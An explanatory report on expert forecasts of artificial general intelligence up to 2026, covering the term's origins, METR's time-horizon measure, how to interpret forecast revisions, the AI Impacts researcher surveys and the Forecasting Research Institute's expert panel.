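# Expert forecasts of artificial general intelligence and the changing use of the term, to December 2026

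## What AGI forecasts predict and how to read them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all mental tasks. People have predicted its arrival for about as long as AI has been a field of research. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrongly predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Those making forecasts today include academic researchers, professional forecasters, and the heads of companies trying to build AGI. Most give a year or a probability. A year such as 2032 means little unless you know which milestone the forecaster had in mind and how uncertain the forecast is.

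### Where the term came from

*Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) contains the earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence". Gubrud argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could tip competing powers into a runaway arms race. By AGI he meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". These systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace people in jobs such as running a mine or planning a battle.

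The phrase did not spread from the 1997 paper. *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, describes how it came up again around 2002. Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on AI with broad, human-level abilities, and their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but used it, and learned of the 1997 paper only some years later. He also criticized the name, writing that no real intelligence is totally general, since every system is better at some problems than at others, and that nobody has a clear idea of what intelligence means.

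The best-known definition since then is in the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter dates from 2018, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Like the 1997 definition, it is based on work rather than mind. "Most" might mean most kinds of job, most hours or most wages. Physical work has economic value too, so on a literal reading an AI that could only use a computer might fall short however clever it was. OpenAI also didn't specify who would judge whether a system meets the definition.

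### Four things a forecast may be about

An AGI forecast may concern what AI can do, what it costs, whether people use it, or whether they agree to call it AGI. Suppose that in 2030 a laboratory shows a system that does every part of an accountant's job as well as a good accountant. For accounting, a forecast about what AI can do would be fulfilled. If the system costs more per hour than the accountant, a forecast about when machines would do the work more cheaply would not yet be fulfilled. Even a cheap system might go unused for years while firms reorganize and regulators require a human signature, so a forecast about use could be fulfilled later still. People might start calling the system AGI at any of these points, or never.

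Large surveys of AI researchers use two milestones that require machines to work better and more cheaply than people. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires this at every task, and full automation of labor (FAOL) requires it in every occupation. Although the two sound nearly alike, the same survey produced a median date of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organization RAND, notes this gap and explains it by saying that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. That explanation looks doubtful, because the FAOL question is about when such machines could be built, not when anyone would put them to work. The 69-year gap looks more like a sign of how strongly people react to wording. Even within a single definition, changing the framing of the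 question can move the answers by ten to fifteen years.

Wording explains only part of the disagreement. Sarma et al. also note that colleagues with a shared background and the same evidence often give very different dates, even when they use the same definition.

The hardest of these thresholds to forecast is general agreement that a system should be called AGI. Fortune (2026) reported in March that some computer scientists avoid the term because nobody can define or measure it, while others suspect companies of liking it for that reason. Agreement is difficult partly because many people now confuse how general a system is with how intelligent it is. Musser separates the two in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026. A pocket calculator has superhuman ability in a narrow domain, while the first large language models were general but barely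 articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds on these grounds that AGI arrived with the early language models, which would leave no future date to forecast. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before the companies took up the term, replies that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the entire internet first.

### Medians and percentiles

A median date is the year by which a forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance. Other percentiles work the same way for other probabilities. In January 2026, for example, Cotra predicted how hard a software task the best AI would complete half the time by the end of the year, measuring difficulty in hours of skilled human work (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The median was 24 hours, the 20th percentile about 15 and the 80th about 40. The forecast therefore gave a 20% chance to anything under about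 15 hours, 60% to the range from 15 to 40, and 20% to anything higher.

Suppose a forecaster's 10th percentile for the arrival of AGI is 2028, the median is 2035 and the 90th percentile is 2070. This forecaster sees a 10% chance of AGI by 2028, an even chance by 2035, and a 10% chance that it still won't have arrived by 2070. The median isn't necessarily the year the forecaster considers most likely, and AGI arriving in 2045 would not show that the forecast was bad.

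A group's median forecast is usually the middle answer. Five forecasters who answer 2038, 2039, 2040, 2041 and 2042 have a median of 2040 and hardly disagree. Five who answer 2028, 2030, 2040, 2075 and 2120 have the same median, but a government that planned around 2040 would be following only one of them. The median can also stay the same when forecasters change their answers. If the forecaster who answered 2120 revises that to 2060, the median is still 2040.

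Some groups instead make a combined forecast by averaging everyone's probabilities for each year, and publish the year when the average reaches 50%. The two methods can give different dates for the same people. Suppose the five put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 95%, 90%, 50%, 40% and 35%. The middle person's median is 2040, but the average is 62%, so the combined forecast reaches 50% before then.

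### The time horizon

Many recent forecasts rely on a measurement by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do the tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. The paper found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluators pay skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and take the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to the results that predicts the chance of success from the task's length, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%. If *h* is the 50% horizon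 and *t* the time a task takes a person, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half, whatever *b* may be.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) cites METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025), which found a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two points put *b* at about 0.8. The curve then implies that GPT-5 has roughly a one-in-four chance of completing an eight-hour task and about a 94% chance of completing a five-minute one. The 50% horizon is more than five times as long as the 80% horizon. If horizons double every seven months, growth by that factor takes about 17 months, so two people who extrapolate the same trend can disagree by well over a year only because they chose different success rates.

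A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, rather than an employee who knows the code. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a computer can check. For tasks that require using a computer by sight, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter.

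METR's time horizon trend looks more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves changed more, rising by 28 to 47% when people's failed attempts were counted. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

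METR's task suite also began to have too few hard tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure with far longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Models kept improving on tasks whose answers a computer can check but were weaker on tasks that call for judgment. For example, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when models were asked to design new evaluations for AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

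The gap between test tasks and ordinary work may be wider. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizons, extrapolated from a general index of benchmark scores, with what OpenAI and Google reported about AI use inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios deserve little trust because a commentator calculated them from dissimilar sources, but a forecast that treats the benchmark horizon as a measure of office work could easily be years too early.

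### When a revision is reasonable

Seven weeks after giving that median of 24 hours, Cotra raised it to a guess of over 100 hours. Anthropic had released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about five hours for the model it had released two and a half months earlier. The estimate was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

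A large change like this looks like a confession, and Cotra's title reads like one. But probability theory has a more exact test. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold later, each weighted by its chance of coming about. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance by 2030 and knows that an important report is on its way. There is a 25% chance that the report will raise the figure to 60%, and a 75% chance that it will lower it to 20%. The average is

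0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 15% + 15% = 30%

which is today's figure. Had it come to 40%, the forecaster would already have had reason to say 40% without waiting for the report. If the good news does come, the forecast doubles overnight, and the forecaster has made no mistake. The 30% already allowed for that jump.

Mistakes show up over a series of revisions. If rises and falls are equally likely and equally large, five moves in a row in the same direction should happen about one time in sixteen. Someone who moves the same way at nearly every update has probably been reacting too little to each piece of news. Direction alone can mislead, though, because rises and falls have to balance in total size, not in number. In the earlier example, where a small fall is three times as likely as a big rise, five falls in a row would happen about 24% of the time. A hundred forecasters who all shift after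 the same result also don't provide a hundred separate signs of error, since they have all reacted to one piece of news.

By this test, the word "again" in Cotra's title is more troubling than the size of the jump. It may be hard to tell whether the larger figure was better, because Cotra thought METR might struggle to build new tasks that could measure the true horizon through the end of the year.

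The averaging rule applies to the probability of a fixed event by a fixed date, but not to median dates. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI, if it has not yet arrived, always has a 7% chance of arriving in the next year. The chance that it has not arrived after *n* years is 0.93^n, which is 52% after nine years and 48% after ten, so the median is about nine and a half years away. If AGI has not arrived a year later, the median is still about nine and a half years away. A forecaster who gave a median of mid-2035 in January 2026 would therefore give mid-2040 in January 2031 without having changed any opinion about AI.

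The averaging rule still holds. In January 2026, this forecaster gives AGI a 51.6% chance of arriving by January 2036. There is a 30.4% chance that it arrives in the first five years, which would raise the probability to 100%. If it hasn't arrived by January 2031, five years remain and the probability falls to 30.4%. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes average 51.6%. A predicted date that moves one year later every year therefore does not necessarily mean that the forecaster is doing a bad job.

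When a year passes without AGI, that alone can move a forecaster's median date later or leave it unchanged, but can't move it earlier. If the date does move earlier, either the forecaster has learned something or found a mistake, or the milestone has become easier.

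## Surveys of published AI researchers since 2016

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked AI researchers almost the same questions about human-level machines since 2016. Keeping the wording fixed prevents the forecast date from moving earlier merely because someone has switched to an easier milestone. But different people answer each time, and their answers depend heavily on seemingly trivial details of wording.

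### Earlier polls

Polls of AI researchers go back at least to the early 1970s, when the British computer scientist Donald Michie asked 67 colleagues in Britain and the United States how long machines would take to show intelligence at an adult human level. The median answer was about fifty years, or the early 2020s.

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) described a poll they had run in 2012 and 2013. It defined "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it an even chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts later used the same term for a much harder test, so the dates aren't directly comparable. The poll had only 170 respondents, and many of them had attended conferences devoted to AGI, so they presumably took AGI more seriously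 than colleagues who hadn't.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts avoided that problem by writing to everyone it could reach who had recently published at leading machine learning venues. In 2016 it invited authors from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and 352 replied.

These surveys define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, to think about "feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. HLMI is harder to reach than AGI as most people define it, because machines must do every other task, physical as well as mental, and do it more cheaply than people. A researcher could therefore consistently expect AGI in 2035 and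 HLMI in 2050.

Other respondents answered about FAOL instead, with the same instructions about jury service and feasibility.

The combined forecast in 2016 gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2061. FAOL was about 120 years away, in the late 2130s.

In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed a new sample and some of the people who had answered in 2016, and published the results as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The new sample put HLMI at about 2060, so opinion seemed not to have moved. But the people who answered both surveys had moved their date from 2062 to 2076. They were only part of the original 352, so the exact size of the shift deserves little weight. Still, it shows that individuals can change their minds while the group's date stays steady. Some may grow more doubtful while more optimistic newcomers join the field.

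AI Impacts ran its second survey in 2022 and received 738 replies. The forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2060, one year earlier than in the 2016 survey. The forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 2164, more than twenty years later than in 2016. It is hard to think of any news about AI that would explain both changes.

The forecast dates changed much more over the next fourteen months. AI Impacts ran its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* in October 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the results. AI Impacts contacted about 20,000 authors from six venues, and 2,778 (15%) took part. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved from 2164 to 2116.

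Grace and colleagues found no notable difference in opinion when they checked whether researchers from the four new venues were more optimistic, which might have explained the change. They also tested part of the change in FAOL, using only respondents who had answered one version of the question, and found it statistically significant (*p* = 0.0052).

The obvious explanation for the change is that OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. It is less clear whether researchers were reacting to what the systems could do or to the attention the systems received. GPT-3, an earlier model in the same line, had been available since 2020, yet forecasts in the 2022 survey had hardly changed.

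Forecasts for individual tasks changed less. Respondents in both years estimated when AI would manage 32 tasks, such as folding laundry. The dates moved one year earlier on average, though 11 moved later. Most of the tasks were forecast to be less than ten years away, so their dates could not have moved thirteen years earlier. Even so, the change in the HLMI date looks more like a shift in general impression, because researchers who had worked out the date from a list of remaining obstacles should have found most of those obstacles shrinking.

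The year by which the combined forecast reached a 10% chance of HLMI also moved only slightly, from 2029 to 2027. The 2022 forecast had already included a 10% chance that machines would outdo people at everything within seven years.

Respondents' views on what would follow HLMI hardly changed. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after HLMI. The median chance that this would be true thirty years after HLMI rose from 50% in 2016 to 60% in 2022 and remained there in 2023. The typical respondent therefore expected a long gap between human-level machines and superintelligence, even as the forecast date for human-level machines moved closer. Grace and colleagues also described the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI does the research itself and speeds up technological progress more than tenfold within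 five years. The median respondent thought this argument about as likely to be right as wrong.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle includes "sooner than we thought", which suggests that the forecast dates had moved earlier again. However, the researchers didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054, as Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Because the results took so long to appear, Sarma and colleagues were still using 2047 as the date from the latest large survey in April 2026, though the answers behind it were two and a half years old. The December 2024 answers also predate METR's first time horizons.

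### Why occupations come 69 years after tasks

Respondents in 2016, 2022 and 2023 put FAOL more than sixty years after HLMI. It should arrive no later than HLMI, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and say that they don't know the cause, though they suggest several possibilities.

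One is that only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume there will be no major disruption to science. People who answered about FAOL may have allowed for wars or economic collapse. A rough calculation shows how much they would have had to allow. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reran the survey's original method and found that the FAOL forecast reaches only 20% by 2051. HLMI has already passed 50% by then. If *d* is the chance of a disruption large enough to stop progress, and disruption accounts for the whole difference, then

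0.50 × (1 − *d*) ≤ 0.20

so *d* is at least 60%. Few AI researchers can have thought it more likely than not that some disaster would halt their field by mid-century. Disruption may account for a few years of the gap, but it can't account for most of it.

The word "occupation" may also make respondents think of physical work, where robots have lagged behind software, and so give later dates than they would for a list of tasks. But before answering about FAOL, respondents had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. The most common answers were in computer and mathematical work (91) and the sciences (77), followed by healthcare and management. Respondents seem to have had work like their own in mind more often than manual trades.

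That preliminary question may have affected the forecasts. The FAOL group considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then tried to think of the hardest job to automate, and only then gave a date for every job. The HLMI group did not consider individual jobs first. People who have just thought about why a job is difficult will probably give a later date than people asked about "every task" in the abstract. This seems the most natural explanation, but AI Impacts would need to randomize the question order to test it.

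Grace and colleagues also think some respondents may have misread FAOL as requiring deployment, as Sarma and colleagues did. If so, part of the 69 years is the time those respondents expect employers, regulators and customers to take to accept automation.

Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from the gap. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi argues that the FAOL date of 2116 should be treated as meaningless. Adamczewski found that the HLMI date has received far more publicity than the FAOL date, and thinks that reporting one without the other misrepresents what researchers said. Both views have some merit. The two dates can't both be right when they are decades apart, but nothing in the survey shows which group was thinking more clearly. Discarding 2116 because it looks absurd would make the HLMI date of 2047 seem much more reliable than it is.

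### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also splits its respondents at random by how it asks the question. Half receive three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and say how many years it will take to reach each one. The other half receive three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and give the probability that the milestone will have arrived by the end of each. Both sets of answers describe a probability that rises over time, and the two curves should match if respondents had settled opinions.

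They don't. The half who gave years for HLMI had a combined 50% point 17 years away, and the half who gave probabilities had one 34 years away. Counting from 2023, that is 2040 or 2057. Adamczewski published the unprocessed answers, which show the same pattern for the middle respondent:

| What respondents received | HLMI, middle answer | FAOL, middle answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 5 years | 40 years |
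| 50% chance | 20 years | 70 years |
| 90% chance | 50 years | 100 years |
| Within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

Researchers forecast HLMI sooner when asked for a year than when asked for a probability. Asked when HLMI becomes as likely as not, they say in 20 years, but those asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years say 30%. The same effect appears for ordinary jobs. For retail salespeople, the median respondent in the half asked for probabilities gave automation a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of those asked for the year when the chance reaches 50% named 2043 or earlier.

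Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate. One plausible reason for the difference is that respondents given fixed probabilities must name a year by which the milestone is 90% likely, even if they think it may never happen. Respondents given fixed years can answer 0% instead.

AI Impacts gives equal weight to the two versions of the question, so the 2047 date combines forecasts from two groups that differed by 17 years. The fall from 2060 is more reliable than the date itself, because both surveys combined the versions in the same way. Even the group with the later forecast in 2023 put HLMI 34 years away, three years earlier than the combined forecast from 2022.

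Estimates of the probability of rare events can be even more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI would wipe out humanity. When the questioners first gave examples of unlikely events with their odds, the estimates fell by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less suggestible, but wording probably affects their estimates too.

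### How many answers become one date

Nobody in the survey draws a whole curve. Each respondent supplies three points, and AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to them, which is a flexible family of curves for waiting times. The probability that the milestone has arrived after *t* years is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

where *k* sets the shape of the curve, *θ* stretches it over a longer or shorter period, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. A computer searches for the *k* and *θ* that bring the curve closest to the three answers. Take someone who gave the middle answers for HLMI, with 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 50. A curve with *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 16.9 years gives 10%, 50% and 88%, which is a good match.

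Other people's answers fit less well, since a curve with two adjustable numbers can't always pass through three points. The computer measures closeness by adding up the squared differences in probability, so it treats a miss of five percentage points as equally serious whether the answer is 50% or 94%. But the step from 94% to 99% changes the odds from about 16 to 1 to 99 to 1, a much larger change than the step from 50% to 55%. Adamczewski found a respondent who had given a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years and whose fitted curve gave it 99.98%. He replaced the gamma curves with ones that pass through all three points exactly. The combined forecast hardly changed, because the bad fits mostly affected the ends of the curves.

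The method of combining the curves makes more difference. AI Impacts averages all respondents' probabilities for each year. Averaging their dates instead would give useless results, because a few respondents entered enormous numbers. The mean answer for when full automation of labor (FAOL) becomes 50% likely was about 784,000 years.

Averaging probabilities keeps one extreme forecast from dominating the result, but differences between very small chances barely affect the average. If two forecasters say 1% and 10%, the average is 5.5%. If the first says 0.1% instead, the average falls only to 5.05%. Some statisticians prefer to multiply the forecasters' odds and take the root, which gives 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. That method fails here because many of the fitted curves are almost exactly 0% or 100% in any given year, and a single zero makes the product zero.

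Adamczewski used the median probability for each year instead. This has the convenience that taking the middle probability in each year and taking the middle year for each probability produce the same curve. Adamczewski also pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers into a single forecast for the automation of all tasks or occupations. The results differ a good deal from the original ones:

| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
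|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The rerun of the original method puts FAOL at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The year 2843 is a result of averaging. If a fifth of respondents think something will take many centuries, the average probability can't pass 80% until dates that some of them consider plausible, however certain the rest are. The median doesn't depend on how distant the doubters' dates are, which is why the pooled forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either of the forecasts above it.

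When Adamczewski plotted each researcher's FAOL probabilities for 2080 and for 2100, the answers formed one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%, with few near the middle. So a typical researcher wouldn't name 2116, a date by which some are nearly certain that machines could do every job and others are nearly certain that they couldn't.

2073 is an uncertain replacement for 2047. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling the two questions is an improvement, and very low confidence that the median is better than the average. The stronger recommendation is to report how much the researchers disagree, which any single date hides. Across the pooled answers for 2048, a quarter of the researchers gave full automation less than a 1% chance and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

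Respondents seem not to have realized how much their forecasts differed. When Grace and colleagues asked them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, only 10% answered "a lot". But even after excluding the highest and lowest 15% of answers, the estimated chance of HLMI within twenty years ranged from 4% to 75% among the half of respondents who gave probabilities.

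### Who answers

Of the researchers invited to take Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), 15% responded. A reader commenting on the survey argued that people who don't worry about AI risk may never have opened it, and would have answered differently from those who did. The forecast dates could be skewed in the same way, because researchers who think human-level AI is a fantasy may see little point in spending 15 minutes predicting when it will arrive.

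Grace answered this criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025, arguing that the response rate was not unusual for so large a mailing. Surveys sent to more than 20,000 people typically get about 10%, and a later survey that recruited AI researchers in a similar way got only 4%. AI Impacts paid respondents and sent many reminders so that taking part didn't depend entirely on interest. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people left when they saw what the questions were about.

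People who work on AI safety were probably more willing to respond, as Grace acknowledges, but there can't have been many of them, because only 10.3% of respondents said the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest. Among people who had given the subject little or no thought, Grace found a median estimate of 5% for the risk of extinction or something similarly bad, the same as everyone else's. This is good evidence about the extinction question but much weaker evidence about dates, because Grace didn't report a similar comparison for HLMI.

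To check for nonresponse bias, AI Impacts looked up the backgrounds of many people who hadn't responded in 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report in a journal version of the results that most groups had responded at similar rates. But researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person on the list, and those who did expected HLMI eleven years earlier than other respondents. A fully representative sample would therefore have given a date somewhat earlier than 2047, whereas critics usually suspect it would have given a later one.

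The correction would be small. If these researchers make up a share *s* of everyone invited, they make up about 0.84*s* of the respondents. Treating the group's date as a simple weighted average, the missing respondents shift it by

11 × (*s* − 0.84*s*) = 1.76*s* years

which is less than two years whatever the value of *s*. Women were also less likely to respond, at about 66% of the average rate, but they made up only around a tenth of the people invited.

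These checks cover researchers' backgrounds but not their opinions, which are harder to look up, so they can't rule out that people who expected later dates were less likely to respond within every group. This bias would have to be very large to affect the forecasts as much as the choice between asking for years and asking for probabilities. It would also have to have changed sharply between 2022 and 2023 to explain the thirteen-year shift in the HLMI forecast.

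Even a representative sample of AI researchers could be wrong about AI. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in building AI systems but have no known skill at forecasting, and that specialists in other fields have often forecast badly. They also see the large effects of question wording as evidence against the accuracy of the answers. They defend the surveys on the grounds that governments and companies have to act on some guess about the future, and that many informed guesses are better than the private guess of whoever is in charge.

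### Questions that use the word AGI

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, ran its own survey for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The survey didn't ask when AGI would arrive, though people often cite it as evidence that researchers think AGI is far away. Someone could believe that current methods will fail and that better ones will arrive within five years. It is also unclear what counts as a current approach, because companies keep changing how they train their models. A respondent who answered "unlikely" in early 2025 might conclude from the systems of late 2026 that they were wrong, or might attribute those systems to the new methods they had thought were missing.

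It is also hard to know how much the name "AGI" affected those answers. Some researchers may reject a claim about AGI that they would accept about machines able to do most mental work, because the word is associated with science fiction and company fundraising. The AI Impacts surveys don't measure this effect, because their questions about human-level machines describe what the machines can do and call the milestone HLMI or full automation of labor. AI Impacts could measure it by giving half of its respondents a description with the AGI label and the other half the same description without it.

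## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2025 to 2026

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better forecasts, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its members answer five or six questions about AI roughly once a month, and the institute plans to keep the panel running for at least three years. LEAP questions the same people each time, while AI Impacts recruits a new set of researchers for each survey, so its forecast dates can change without anyone changing their mind.

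### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. They were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The institute wanted the experts a government would be most likely to consult, so it invited highly cited computer scientists and economists, contributors to the largest AI models, staff of heavily funded AI companies, and researchers at think tanks such as Brookings and RAND. Invitees could recommend others. More than half of the panel are economists or policy researchers, two groups that the AI Impacts surveys didn't try to reach.

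The institute's lists eventually held 4,013 names, and 280 of those people (about 7%) completed a survey. That is less than half the response rate AI Impacts got in 2023, though the institute asked for 30 to 40 minutes every month rather than 15 minutes once. The panel's other 59 experts presumably came through recommendations and *TIME* magazine's lists of influential people in AI.

People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long worried about AI, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who responded. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who responded. The institute corrected for these imbalances by weighting the answers, which made a laboratory employee's answer count about twice as much. The weighting hardly changed the main results, but it can't correct for differences between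 the laboratory employees who had time for a monthly survey and the colleagues who didn't.

The institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the superforecasters finished in the top 2% of a large forecasting tournament run for US intelligence agencies. The institute chose the members of the public largely for their effort in its earlier studies. Not everyone answers every time, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

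Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and accurate forecasters can win prizes as well. The institute bases the prizes on proper scoring rules, under which people do best on average by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score is the standard example. Someone who reports a probability *p* gets a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't. If the person's real belief is *q*, the expected penalty is

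q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. A panelist who exaggerates to make a point should therefore expect to lose money.

Such a rule needs a definite outcome to score against. No official statistic records whether AGI exists or whether AI progress has been rapid, so the institute scores forecasts on these questions against the panel's own later opinion.

Murphy and colleagues found little difference between the kinds of expert. They compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers in pairs, and only 32 of 408 comparisons were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. The groups are small, so the comparisons could have missed moderate differences, but the results don't support the common belief that economists are skeptical and company employees enthusiastic. Superforecasters mostly agreed with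 the experts, and where they differed, they usually expected less progress. Todd found that both groups underestimated recent progress, superforecasters by more.

### The impact question

In its first survey, in the summer of 2025, the institute asked how large AI's effect on human society would be by the end of 2040. It asked again between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Both times it used the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer Nate Silver proposed in the book *On the Edge*. The scale has ten levels and is roughly logarithmic, like the one for earthquakes, so each step up multiplies the impact. Panelists divided 100% among levels 5 to 10. The average answers in 2026 come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and the last row of this table is what remains after the top three levels:

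| Level | Comparable to | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 8, technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 7 or lower | Credit cards (level 7) | 30% | 34.5% |

Experts thus gave a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity. The figure in 2025 was 63%, but the two surveys didn't have exactly the same respondents. For a fairer comparison, the institute looked only at people who had answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters. It multiplied each level by the probability the person had given it and added up the results, which gives that person's expected level. The group averages were:

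| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A panelist who moves 20 percentage points of probability from level 7 to level 8 raises the expected level by 0.20. The average expert's forecast changed by about that much, and the average superforecaster's by nearly twice as much, which narrowed the gap between the two groups by just over half.

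The institute also reports that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a point. One point is a large change on this scale, so some of the 74% may have changed their minds substantially. Someone who was certain of level 7 in 2025 and thought levels 7 and 8 equally likely in 2026 would have moved only half a point. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

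In the meantime, METR's 80% time horizon rose from 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to an hour and a half for the best model by April 2026. Panelists could reasonably have made only small revisions after such progress. The question concerns a fixed date, so the averaging rule applies, and a panelist who had already expected horizons to triple had no reason to revise their forecast when they did.

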